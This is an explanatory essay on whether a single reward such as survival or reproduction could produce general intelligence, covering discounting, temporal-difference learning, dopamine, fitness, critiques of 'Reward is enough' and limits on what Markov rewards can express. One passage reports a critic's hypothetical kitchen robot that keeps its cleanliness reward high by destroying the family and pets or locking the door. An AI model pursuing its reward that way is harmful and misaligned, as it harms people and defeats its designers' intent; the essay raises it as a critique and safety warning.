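# Can a single reward, such as survival or reproduction, produce general intelligence?

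## Reward, return and fitness

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn by trial and error to obtain more reward. "Reward" here means a single number that an agent receives at each step and learns to increase over time. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 at every other moment; a kitchen robot might receive a score for cleanliness. Some researchers hold that pursuing one such number in a rich enough world would be enough to produce general intelligence. They cite evolution as the precedent, since natural selection favours only reproductive success and yet it produced human beings.

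*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), written at the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known statement of this view. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts. For example, people swim across water and ski across snow, and someone who cannot speak can write or sign. The definition concerns only behaviour, so a system could meet it without being conscious or thinking as people do.

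The claim joins a concept from engineering, reward, to a concept from biology, fitness. Whether the two fit together depends on details of each.

### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning splits the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step, the agent receives an observation and selects an action. The environment then changes, partly because of that action, and produces a new observation and a reward. In an example from Silver and colleagues, a squirrel's observations come from its senses, its actions are commands to its muscles, and its reward might be a fall in hunger.

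An agent's policy is the rule it uses to select actions. A simple policy is a table that lists one action for each possible observation, but this fails when observations leave out information the agent needs. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different turn. An agent in that maze needs some memory of where it has been. Policies therefore usually depend on an internal state, which the agent updates with each observation. In this framework, learning means changing the policy in response to the rewards that follow from it. Learning also requires some exploration, because an agent that always repeats the best action it has found so far may never find a better one.

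Silver and colleagues count only the decision-making part as the agent, so the body belongs to the environment. On this view, a squirrel's empty stomach is part of its environment, just as a tree is, and hunger can count as a signal from outside. Murphy also describes an arrangement in which the agent computes rewards internally by comparing its own state with a goal. The mathematics of learning can be the same either way. For an animal, though, the second arrangement is a useful reminder that nothing in the forest supplies a numerical reward. If a squirrel has a reward at all, its own nervous system produces it, and one can ask how it came to produce that reward rather than another.

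Silver and colleagues add that any real agent has finite memory and must act in real time. A lion, for example, keeps attacking while its prey is still working out what to do. Squirrels and robots therefore don't find the best possible policy, and "maximising reward" should be read loosely, as doing well by that measure within the agent's limits.

### Return and discounting

A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, because eating the last of the stored food pays now and costs later. What the agent's learning aims at is the return, the total reward from now on. Most formulations discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a power of a number $\gamma$ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If the current step is step 0 and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return is

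$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Suppose a foraging animal has three steps left before dark and a choice of two routes. The near route passes two poor bushes and yields rewards of 2, 2 and 0. The far route yields 1, 0 and then 5, from a good tree at the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the returns are:

- near route: $2 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 0 = 3.8$
- far route: $1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 5.05$

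The far route has the higher return. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 reduces the weight on future rewards without changing the rewards themselves or the world. The near route then has the higher return, 3 compared with 2.25 for the far route.

Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when the interaction has no fixed end, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. He also interprets discounting by $\gamma$ as assuming that the interaction will end at each step with probability $1 - \gamma$, an interpretation that suits living things rather well. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ behaves as though it expected to last about ten steps.

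A proposal to use survival as the single reward must also specify the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much future rewards count. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that never dies has a return of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, but one that dies after 22 steps already collects about 9.0, so it has little to gain from learning to live longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent that never dies has a return of 100, while the one that dies after 22 steps has a return of only about 20.

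### Value and prediction error

An agent cannot observe its return in advance, so many learning methods have it estimate one. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to its policy. A hungry squirrel at the foot of a full oak is in a state of high value even though it has eaten nothing yet. The agent improves its estimates by comparing each one with what happens next. When it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the prediction error is

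$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

and the agent shifts its old estimate $V(s)$ a small fraction of the way in the direction of the error. Say the squirrel's estimate was 2, it receives no reward on this step, and it arrives at a state it values at 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0 + 3.6 - 2 = 1.6$. The earlier state was better than the estimate implied, and if the agent corrects by a tenth of the error its new estimate is 2.16. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes the intuition in the same way: a sudden rise in value means that the states before it were undervalued, so far as the rise was predictable. The method, temporal-difference learning, allows an agent to learn on steps where it receives no reward at all, because news of a good tree travels backwards, one state at a time, to the paths that lead there.

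Brains seem to do something similar. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague on dopamine-releasing neurons in the macaque midbrain. Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, fired at their usual rate when a fully expected one arrived, and fired less when an expected one failed to come. This is almost exactly the pattern of $\delta$. Later experiments found the same pattern in other species and with other recording methods. When experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, this caused the animals to learn about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

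Neuroscientists widely think that many dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, but this standard model does not explain everything dopamine neurons do. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that some of these neurons show quite different activity, that some respond when the kind of reward changes but its size does not, and that dopamine plays a role in learning without any reward. They expect researchers either to improve the model significantly or to abandon it. Research on dopamine supports the view that animals learn partly from something like a reward. It does not establish that all of an animal's learning depends on one number, and some of the findings are evidence against this.

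### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ in inherited traits that affect how many offspring they leave. The variants that leave more offspring then become more common. Suppose one in a hundred microbes in a large population that reproduces by dividing carries a variant that leaves 1.1 descendants per generation for every 1 that the others leave. After 49 generations the carriers are just over half the population, and after 100 they are more than 99 per cent of it. The proportions change even though each microbe keeps the traits it started with and learns nothing.

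Fitness measures how well an organism or a gene does at leaving copies in later generations. It differs from health, strength and long life. A mule may live for decades, but it is almost always sterile, so its fitness, counted in its own offspring, is zero. Survival contributes to fitness only so far as it leads to reproduction, by the animal itself or, on wider measures, by its relatives. This is one reason to distinguish a reward for surviving from a reward for reproducing. Biologists usually use "fitness" to mean an expected number rather than the actual count, since lightning can kill a well-adapted squirrel as easily as a poorly adapted one. The exact measure depends on the model.

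Selection and learning both involve trying variations and keeping what works, but selection changes a population over generations, while learning changes one agent within its life. They also use different information. Selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves, without identifying which of its actions helped and which did harm, whereas a learning agent can correct itself after every step.

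Silver and colleagues suggest that the maximisation of fitness may explain the brain a human baby is born with, and that trial-and-error learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain. An animal might need both, since a newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn what lions do. Engineers can imitate either process. An evolutionary algorithm scores each program in a population over a whole trial, then fills the next generation with altered copies of the best, while a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts itself as it goes. When an experimenter reports that artificial agents "evolved" or "learned" to survive, it helps to check which process was used.

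### Three questions

With these terms in hand, it is possible to pull apart three questions that discussions of the subject often run together.

The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be written as a reward. It goes back to Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. The hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express in numbers, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can build an agent that learns from the reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) report in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that whether a goal can be written as a reward depends on whether the preferences behind it satisfy five formal conditions.

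The reward-is-enough hypothesis of 2021 holds that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be expressed as maximising a number. Either could easily be true without the other. Perhaps some human ideal, such as a just society, cannot be expressed this way, but an agent with a simpler goal, such as keeping its battery charged in a difficult world, might still become generally intelligent. Or perhaps every goal can be expressed this way, but an agent rewarded for winning at noughts and crosses would still learn only that game. Whether maximising one reward would produce general intelligence depends heavily on the environment and on how well the agent learns, whereas whether a number can express every goal does not.

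The second question is also awkward because general intelligence, as defined above, involves a variety of goals, whereas an agent with one reward has in a sense only one. Silver and colleagues argue that pursuing one goal gives an agent many subgoals of its own, since an animal in a complicated world has to forage, fight and flee to do well by any single measure. It is less clear whether such an agent would be equally flexible about goals that somebody else set for it, as many people want an artificial general intelligence to be. The definition could refer to either kind of goal.

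Silver and colleagues write that reproductive success "can be seen as one possible reward signal", and the appeal to evolution depends on something like this claim. But a reward is a number that an agent receives, so the claim must specify which agent receives it and when. If the agent is the whole evolving population, fitness does steer its changes, but it improves a lineage rather than an individual mind gathering experience. If the agent is a single animal, the number has to reach that animal while it can still use it. A Pacific salmon spawns once and then dies, so a reward for spawning would come too late to improve anything it does. Even an animal that breeds every year has no offspring at nearly all time steps, and its grandchildren may be born after it dies. Silver and colleagues regard intermediate feedback as essential for learning over long streams of experience, and a count of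 descendants provides very little of it. Their answer is that an animal learns from an internal reward "in the service of fitness maximisation". On this account, the number that drives an animal's learning is not its fitness, and how closely the two agree is an empirical question.

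## The argument that one reward is enough

An animal's internal reward may follow its fitness only loosely, but Silver and colleagues think that general intelligence does not depend on having exactly the right reward. They argue that in a world as complicated as the natural one, an agent needs much the same abilities whether it is rewarded for getting food, having offspring or collecting pebbles.

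"Reward is enough" contrasts its view that a single reward can produce general intelligence with the usual practice in AI research of giving each ability its own goal. Researchers have treated perception as the task of labelling objects in images, language as the task of parsing sentences, and social intelligence as the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. These definitions describe what an ability does but not why anything would have it. An animal tells crocodiles from logs because a mistake could kill it. A single goal also determines how abilities fit together, since the animal recognises the crocodile in order to decide whether to swim.

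The argument has four steps:

1. Rich environments demand many abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and dealing with others.
2. Behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
3. This holds for many different rewards, so nobody has to design the reward with the abilities in mind.
4. A sufficiently good learning agent in such an environment will find behaviour of this kind.

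Steps 1 to 3 concern the best possible behaviour, and they could be true even if no agent ever learned to behave that way. Step 4 is about learning, and Silver and colleagues offer it as a conjecture.

### What a squirrel has to be able to do

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose reward is a fall in hunger. To keep hunger low all year, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. Other squirrels steal, so it also helps to bluff about where the nuts are. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering or bluffing. Silver and colleagues say it needs these abilities because without them it would go hungry more often.

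"Reward is enough" leaves the word "demand" informal, although its argument depends heavily on it. One way to make the word exact is to say that an environment, together with a reward, demands ability $A$ at level $c$ if every policy $\pi$ with expected return $J(\pi) \geq c$ shows $A$. Step 2 is then true by definition, so the argument rests on step 1, whose truth depends on $c$. Suppose a squirrel that never bluffs can reach at most 90 per cent of the maximum return. The environment then demands bluffing of a squirrel that reaches 95 per cent, but a squirrel that reaches 85 per cent may never bluff. Real agents fall short of the maximum, so the abilities of a perfect squirrel are a poor guide to those an actual one must have.

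Glukhov (2022), a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, disputes the argument in *Reward is not enough* using another of its examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues write that such a robot must have, among other things, enough language to predict future mess from conversation and enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot wouldn't need these abilities, because it could keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family.

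Glukhov means this partly as a warning about safety, but it is also a counterexample to the claim about abilities. A milder version works just as well, because a robot that locks the kitchen door needs neither language nor skill with children. Silver and colleagues could answer that a hungry family would break the lock, and that holding off a determined family takes a lot of intelligence. They may be right, but then the abilities the robot needs depend on what the family does and on exactly what the reward measures, and one would have to work them out case by case.

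### Pebbles and batteries

Silver and colleagues use a deliberately trivial reward to show how little the choice of reward matters. An agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect many pebbles, it may need to find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually found a company. Their hypothesis is that these abilities arise without anyone having aimed at them. They distinguish this from the much weaker claim that a chosen behaviour can always be produced by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for each object it identifies correctly.

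The pebble example works because the reward has no ceiling, and because the agent cares enough about the distant future. Suppose picking up pebbles by hand yields 1 per step for ever, while building a machine yields nothing for 100 steps and then 10 per step for ever. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the returns are

$$G_{\text{hand}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{machine}} = \frac{10\,\gamma^{100}}{1-\gamma}$$

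With $\gamma = 0.99$, building the machine gives a discounted return of about 366, compared with 100 for picking by hand. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are about 1.2 and 20, so the more short-sighted agent maximises its return by walking along the beach and picking by hand for ever, which requires no engineering.

Some rewards take little intelligence to maximise. An agent that receives 1 for every step in which it stays still can maximise its return by never moving, and any behaviour is optimal for an agent that receives 1 at every step whatever it does. Silver and colleagues claim only that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward, which leaves room for exceptions like these. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) raises a separate objection, that an agent with a single number to maximise may never learn to weigh conflicting objectives.

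Silver and colleagues come closest to the subject of survival when they discuss general intelligence. They write that if an artificial agent's stream of experience is sufficiently rich, singular goals "such as battery-life or survival" may require it to achieve a wide variety of subgoals, so maximising the reward should be enough to yield an artificial general intelligence. The argument depends mostly on how rich the experience is. A robot in a quiet office can maximise its battery life by plugging itself in and staying there. It needs to do more only if the power fails, its parts wear out, or someone else needs the socket. One could keep adding difficulties until only general intelligence would keep the robot charged, but the conclusion would then follow mainly from the choice of difficulties.

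### AlphaZero

The main evidence in the paper is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 at every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics, endgames and the shapes that stones form on the board, using different methods for each, and had found the results very hard to combine. AlphaZero learned all of these together. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. When DeepMind applied the same algorithm to chess, it learned different skills, including king safety and the mobility of pieces.

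This supports the idea that one sparse reward can produce several abilities that nobody rewarded separately, but the evidence comes from a very small world. Silver and colleagues call their examples "far narrower in scope" than the environments that animals face. Their other examples are agents that learned to play Atari games from the score and robots that learned to grip objects using camera images.

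Roitblat, a critic of the hypothesis, points out in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that before AlphaZero learned anything, its designers gave it the rules of the game, a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, and a method of searching the tree of possible moves. AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. It could only make moves in the game, not pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor. Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly.

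DeepMind's algorithm could learn any of three games, but it had to be trained separately for each one, producing three specialists. This is evidence that the learning method is general, but Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as the flexibility of a single agent. A squirrel, for example, can switch from foraging to fleeing without learning from scratch each time.

### Whether an agent would find the behaviour

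Silver and colleagues reason that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its return, it must eventually acquire any ability it repeatedly needs in its environment. They set no limit on how much experience this learning would take. They also accept that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments.

Learning that "ultimately" succeeds can take a very long time. Suppose an agent has four possible actions at each step and receives its first reward only after one particular sequence of 20 actions. An agent that acts at random will hit on the sequence about once in $4^{20}$ attempts, or once in 1.1 trillion. Until then, every sequence it tries earns nothing, so it has no improvement to build on. Founding a pebble company takes more than 20 correct actions, so an agent acting at random would be even less likely to succeed.

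Silver and colleagues answer that the agent can learn from more than the reward. It can estimate the value of intermediate states, build a model that predicts what it will observe next, and watch other agents. These give it something to learn from on steps when it receives no reward. The answer is reasonable, but it narrows the meaning of "enough". One reward may be enough as a goal, while most of the information the agent needs to reach that goal comes from elsewhere.

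The argument also assumes an agent that can keep learning throughout its life, which current neural networks have trouble doing. According to course slides from McGill University (2026), deep reinforcement-learning agents lose plasticity, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. One remedy in the slides, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the network's units. If such remedies work well, the loss of plasticity is an engineering problem and is little evidence against the hypothesis.

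Innate knowledge is harder to fit into the argument. Silver and colleagues concede that an agent needs some knowledge before it has any experience to learn from, as a newborn gazelle needs to know how to escape a lion. Evolution supplies this knowledge in animals, and the designer supplies it in machines. They expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer, because the things an agent might need to know soon exceed what it can hold. For example, a person born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while a person born in Africa needs to know about savannah and lions. This is a good argument that an agent needs to learn, but it doesn't settle how much the agent needs to know at the start.

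Roitblat argues that reward can only select among actions an agent can already produce, so a mouse put in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Evolution produced bats by accumulating mutations over an enormous number of lives. If reproductive success is the reward that produced human intelligence, then the experience required includes all of our ancestors' lives as well as one childhood. An engineer who starts with a blank agent has to repeat a large part of that process or find a way around it, most obviously by building knowledge into the agent.

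### Is the hypothesis too vague to test?

Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also considers it circular, because Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares them to the character in Molière who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

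He is partly right. If an environment demands an ability, the best behaviour in it must show that ability, almost by definition. But the hypothesis also claims that natural environments demand planning or language, and that agents can learn these things from one reward. Both claims could be false, yet it is hard to name a result that would count against the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues describe a good agent as one that performs well, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If an agent in a rich world fails to develop language, a supporter can say that the agent was not good enough. If it earns a high return without language, the supporter can say that the world was not rich enough.

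The problem is worse for animals, because nobody has written down a squirrel's reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that some reward can be found to fit any behaviour. So we learn nothing from finding that a squirrel's behaviour is consistent with maximising some reward. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) similarly objects that defining intelligence as the maximisation of an internal reward can explain observations afterwards but gives no direct way to measure anything.

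Researchers could do better by fixing the details in advance. For instance, they might predict that agents rewarded only for food, in a specified simulated forest with thieves in it, will learn to mislead other agents about their stores within a stated amount of experience. That prediction could fail, and although one failure would not refute the general hypothesis, a long series of them, even as learning algorithms improved, should make anyone doubt it. "Almost meaningless" therefore seems too strong. Roitblat is more convincing when he says that the paper mostly shows its examples to be consistent with the hypothesis and seldom considers other explanations.

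### The trouble with microbes

Bacteria have reproduced successfully for billions of years without a brain. If reproductive success is the reward and the Earth is the rich environment, then many lineages have achieved a high return without general intelligence.

Silver and colleagues have a reply, because they hold that different environments call for different forms of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees. If the body counts as part of the environment, a bacterium and a squirrel in the same wood face different problems. The bacterium cannot see a hawk or carry a nut, so knowing about hawks and nuts would not help it, and the machinery for knowing about them would use energy that it could use to divide.

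Counting the body as part of the problem seems right for a single bacterium. It works less well for evolution as a whole, because natural selection also changes bodies. If the evolving lineage is the agent, its body is part of the solution. In that case, the ancestors of bacteria and squirrels started on the same planet with the same reward, but only a few lineages developed large brains, and most did well without them.

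Natural selection need not find the best possible way to reproduce, because it compares variants only with rivals that actually exist. This is a problem for any supporter who insists on strict maximisation and says that bacteria have not achieved it. The history of life shows that selection for reproductive success can produce general intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that such selection reliably does so, especially since anyone who asks the question belongs to a lineage in which it happened.

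Explaining different outcomes by differences in environment also raises a doubt about the paper's title, "Reward is enough". With reproductive success as the reward, the outcome ranges from a bacterium to a human being, depending on the environment. Yet according to Silver and colleagues, changing the reward from food to pebbles in the same environment produces much the same abilities. Roitblat remarks that "at a minimum, the environment also plays a role", and these comparisons suggest that it plays a larger role than the reward.

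Glukhov draws a similar lesson from economics. In some models, simulated traders with almost no intelligence produce believable market behaviour, and he suggests that the complexity comes from the rules of the market. These models show that rules can produce complex results without intelligent agents. But the traders don't become intelligent, so the models don't show whether a complex world makes its agents intelligent, which is the question here.

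Silver and colleagues asked which generic objective could give rise to all forms of intelligence, and they openly set aside the question of which environment would produce the most intelligence. Reward maximisation may well be the answer to their question. But if it is common to every case of intelligence, it does little to explain why intelligence developed in one case and not another, just as oxygen does little to explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not. The word "enough" is also misleading for anyone who wants to build an intelligent agent. TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence* (2021) summarises the proposal as calling for a well-defined reward, a complex environment and the right learning algorithm. Of the three, the reward looks like the easiest to supply.

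### Predicting human text

The rival approach to producing general abilities begins without a reward. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous collection of human writing. After each prediction, training adjusts the network to give the actual next word a higher probability.

Prediction has a practical advantage over a sparse reward. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives at most one bit of information for the whole game, while a model predicting text gets a correction at every word. The text also records what people have already found out, so the model can learn the results of centuries of trial and error without repeating the process.

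Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that prediction alone would fall short because it includes no principle for choosing actions. They added that imitation may limit an agent to things people already know how to do. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. They similarly objected that one cannot direct the minimisation of surprise towards a variety of goals.

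The point about action is weaker than it looks, because much human writing records people pursuing goals, and a model that can continue such a record can also propose the next action in it. The point about novelty is harder to dismiss, and both Silver and Sutton still make it. Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This may be true of models trained only by imitation, but it applies less to the leading models of 2026, which are no longer trained that way.

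Those models combine the two methods. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for results such as correct answers and working code. The models' success is a poor test of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, because such a model can already write and has learned a great deal about the world before it receives its first reward. The later training also uses many rewards on many separate tasks, whereas the hypothesis concerns one reward in one continuing world. A supporter can say that reinforcement learning supplied what imitation lacked, and a sceptic can reply, with Roitblat, that reward merely selected among abilities that prediction had already produced. Giving the same rewards to an untrained network would not be a much better test, because it would almost never produce a correct proof by stringing words together at random. Its failure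 would show how useful the text was, but not what an agent might learn in a world where partial success is possible.

Agents that learn from reward alone would be better evidence, but the best-known successes among them are still in games and narrow kinds of robot control. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown repeats a stronger claim, that deep reinforcement learning has settled on stable, successful policies only in highly constrained environments, because larger worlds require too much data and time. This claim is second-hand and weak evidence, but it fits the examples that Silver and colleagues chose, since even a robot gripping real objects has one small task to learn.

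The success of text prediction weakens one reason for believing that reward is enough. Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement-learning agents may be the only feasible solution in very complex environments, which was easier to accept before AI had advanced so far by predicting text. The claim that reward is *enough* could still be true, because reward and prediction could each produce general intelligence. Its supporters can also fairly answer that language models learn from text written by intelligent people, whereas evolution produced intelligence without any existing examples.

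### Two companies

Two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough* now run companies built on learning from experience, an approach they argued for together in a 2025 essay, "The Era of Experience". David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and in September it added six "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver regards language models as limited because they depend on human knowledge. The article adds that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect a lot from such models.

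Sequoia Capital, an investor in Ineffable Intelligence, describes the company's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation", only an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, by another investor, EQT Ventures, appeals to evolution, with survival as the feedback. Such an agent would test the hypothesis far better than a language model does. But somebody has to build the agent's world, and a great deal of human knowledge could enter through its design. The investment shows that the investors are confident, but it isn't evidence that the method works.

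Richard Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes the lab's first research post, on a basic weakness in how neural networks learn. The standard method distributes every error across all the network's parameters, so the network learns noise along with real patterns. Sutton and Javed propose an algorithm that credits only signals that predict something, and in their own tests it found the pattern where the standard method failed. This result is about learning from noisy data and is far from general intelligence, and The Next Web leaves open whether the lab will succeed.

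Sutton's reasons for starting the company bear more directly on the 2021 argument than its results so far. He calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants fundamentally new ideas. If he is right, the sufficiently good learning agent that the argument depends on does not exist yet. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders also defend a "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations for as long as it acts. That would be a difficulty for Silver's company too, if the world it builds for its agent is simulated. In Sutton's own design, outlined in *The Oak Architecture*, the agent continually constructs new features of its experience and sets itself subtasks based on them, so even here it spends much of its time learning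 from problems it has set itself.

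## Which goals a single number can express

An agent that sets its own subtasks still needs an overall goal to judge them by. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be "well thought of ..." maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time.

A scalar is a single number rather than a list of numbers. The cumulative sum of rewards, with or without discounting, is the return. "Expected value" means that when outcomes depend on chance, the agent should maximise its average return over them. Each of these details excludes some goals, and critics have objected to all of them.

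*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why it matters whether every goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If he was right, and if every goal can be expressed as a reward, then anyone who builds a good enough reward maximiser has built an AI. If some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, nobody can ask even a perfect reward maximiser to pursue them.

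### What counts as a task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has to translate a task into a Markov reward for Bob, a learning agent who responds only to rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. A reward that depended on anything in the past would be hard to learn, because the number of possible pasts grows very quickly with their length.

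If the task is to follow one particular policy, Alice can easily turn it into a reward by giving Bob 1 whenever he takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this makes the question rather trivial, at least for policies that always take the same action in the same state. It is also the weak claim that Silver and colleagues distinguished from their own, since Alice can only reward the right actions if she already knows what they are.

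Naming the best policy also leaves out how bad the others are. Suppose Bob is on a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If he never leaves the starting square, he fails, and if he walks into the fire, he also fails, but Alice would much prefer the first. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Each policy in the set must have a higher value, measured from the starting state, than every policy outside it. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for best.
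- An ordering of policies. Alice might rank some policies as excellent, some as tolerable and some as disastrous. She need not rank every pair.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is close to a technicality, because two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches have the same value, so no reward can make one better than the other. Other examples are quite ordinary requests. On a grid, for instance, no Markov reward makes the four policies that always move in the same direction (left, right, up or down) better than all the rest.

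### Tea and coffee

A smaller example shows why. A robot serves a guest one drink every morning and one every evening, forever. It can bring tea or coffee, and the guest doesn't mind which, but wants the same drink at both times of day. The two states, morning and evening, alternate whatever the robot does. The robot has four policies, TT, CC, TC and CT, where the first letter is the morning drink and the second is the evening drink. Only TT and CC are acceptable.

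Let $m_T$ and $m_C$ be the rewards for tea and coffee in the morning, and $e_T$ and $e_C$ the rewards in the evening. A Markov reward has nothing else to depend on here, because the next state is always the same. If the robot starts in the morning, its morning rewards arrive at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and its evening rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The value of serving $a$ in the morning and $b$ in the evening is therefore

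$$V_{ab} = m_a(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots) + e_b(\gamma+\gamma^3+\dots) = \frac{m_a+\gamma e_b}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is a morning term plus an evening term, and neither term depends on the other drink. Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

$$V_{TT}+V_{CC} = \frac{m_T+m_C+\gamma(e_T+e_C)}{1-\gamma^2} = V_{TC}+V_{CT}$$

If TT and CC were both strictly better than TC and CT, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of the four rewards works, whatever the discount factor. For example, giving a reward of 1 for tea at both times makes TT the best policy but CC the worst.

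Abel and colleagues use the same example with the labels swapped in one state, so the agent must take different actions in the two states. The problem also arises in larger worlds. With a Markov reward, an agent can always get from a worse policy to a best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without losing value along the way. The acceptable policies must therefore be linked by such single changes. TT and CC differ in two states, and every route between them passes through a policy the guest dislikes.

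The difficulty disappears if the robot's state includes the last drink it served. The designer can then give a reward of 1 whenever the robot repeats that drink and 0 otherwise. A robot that serves only tea, or only coffee, receives 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$. Alternating between the two gives a return of 0, and any behaviour that ever switches drinks gives a return below 9.

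So whether a reward can express a task depends on what the state contains. Bowling and colleagues describe a reward that depends on the whole history. If $u(h)$ is the value that someone places on a history $h$, each new event is rewarded by the amount it adds to $u$. The rewards then sum to the value of the history, so they express the goal exactly. But computing them may require a complete memory of the past, which no real agent has. Animals carry some of the memory they need in their bodies, since an empty stomach is a record of missed meals.

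### Finding a reward when one exists

For a particular task in a finite world, Alice can use Abel and colleagues' algorithms to find a reward that expresses the task or to determine that none exists.

The algorithms first compute how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy TC has a discounted count of about 5.26 for morning tea, about 4.74 for evening coffee, and zero for morning coffee and evening tea. A policy's value is the sum of these counts multiplied by the corresponding rewards, so "TT is better than TC" becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. Linear programming then looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin. In the tea and coffee example, the largest margin is zero, so the algorithm reports that no reward satisfies them all.

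For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state, so its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The method requires that Alice be able to use any number as a reward. If she can use only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

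Abel and colleagues also measured how common inexpressible tasks are. In small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the tea and coffee problem is not an isolated case. But it is little guide to how often the problem would arise in practice, because a random set of policies seldom resembles anything a person would want.

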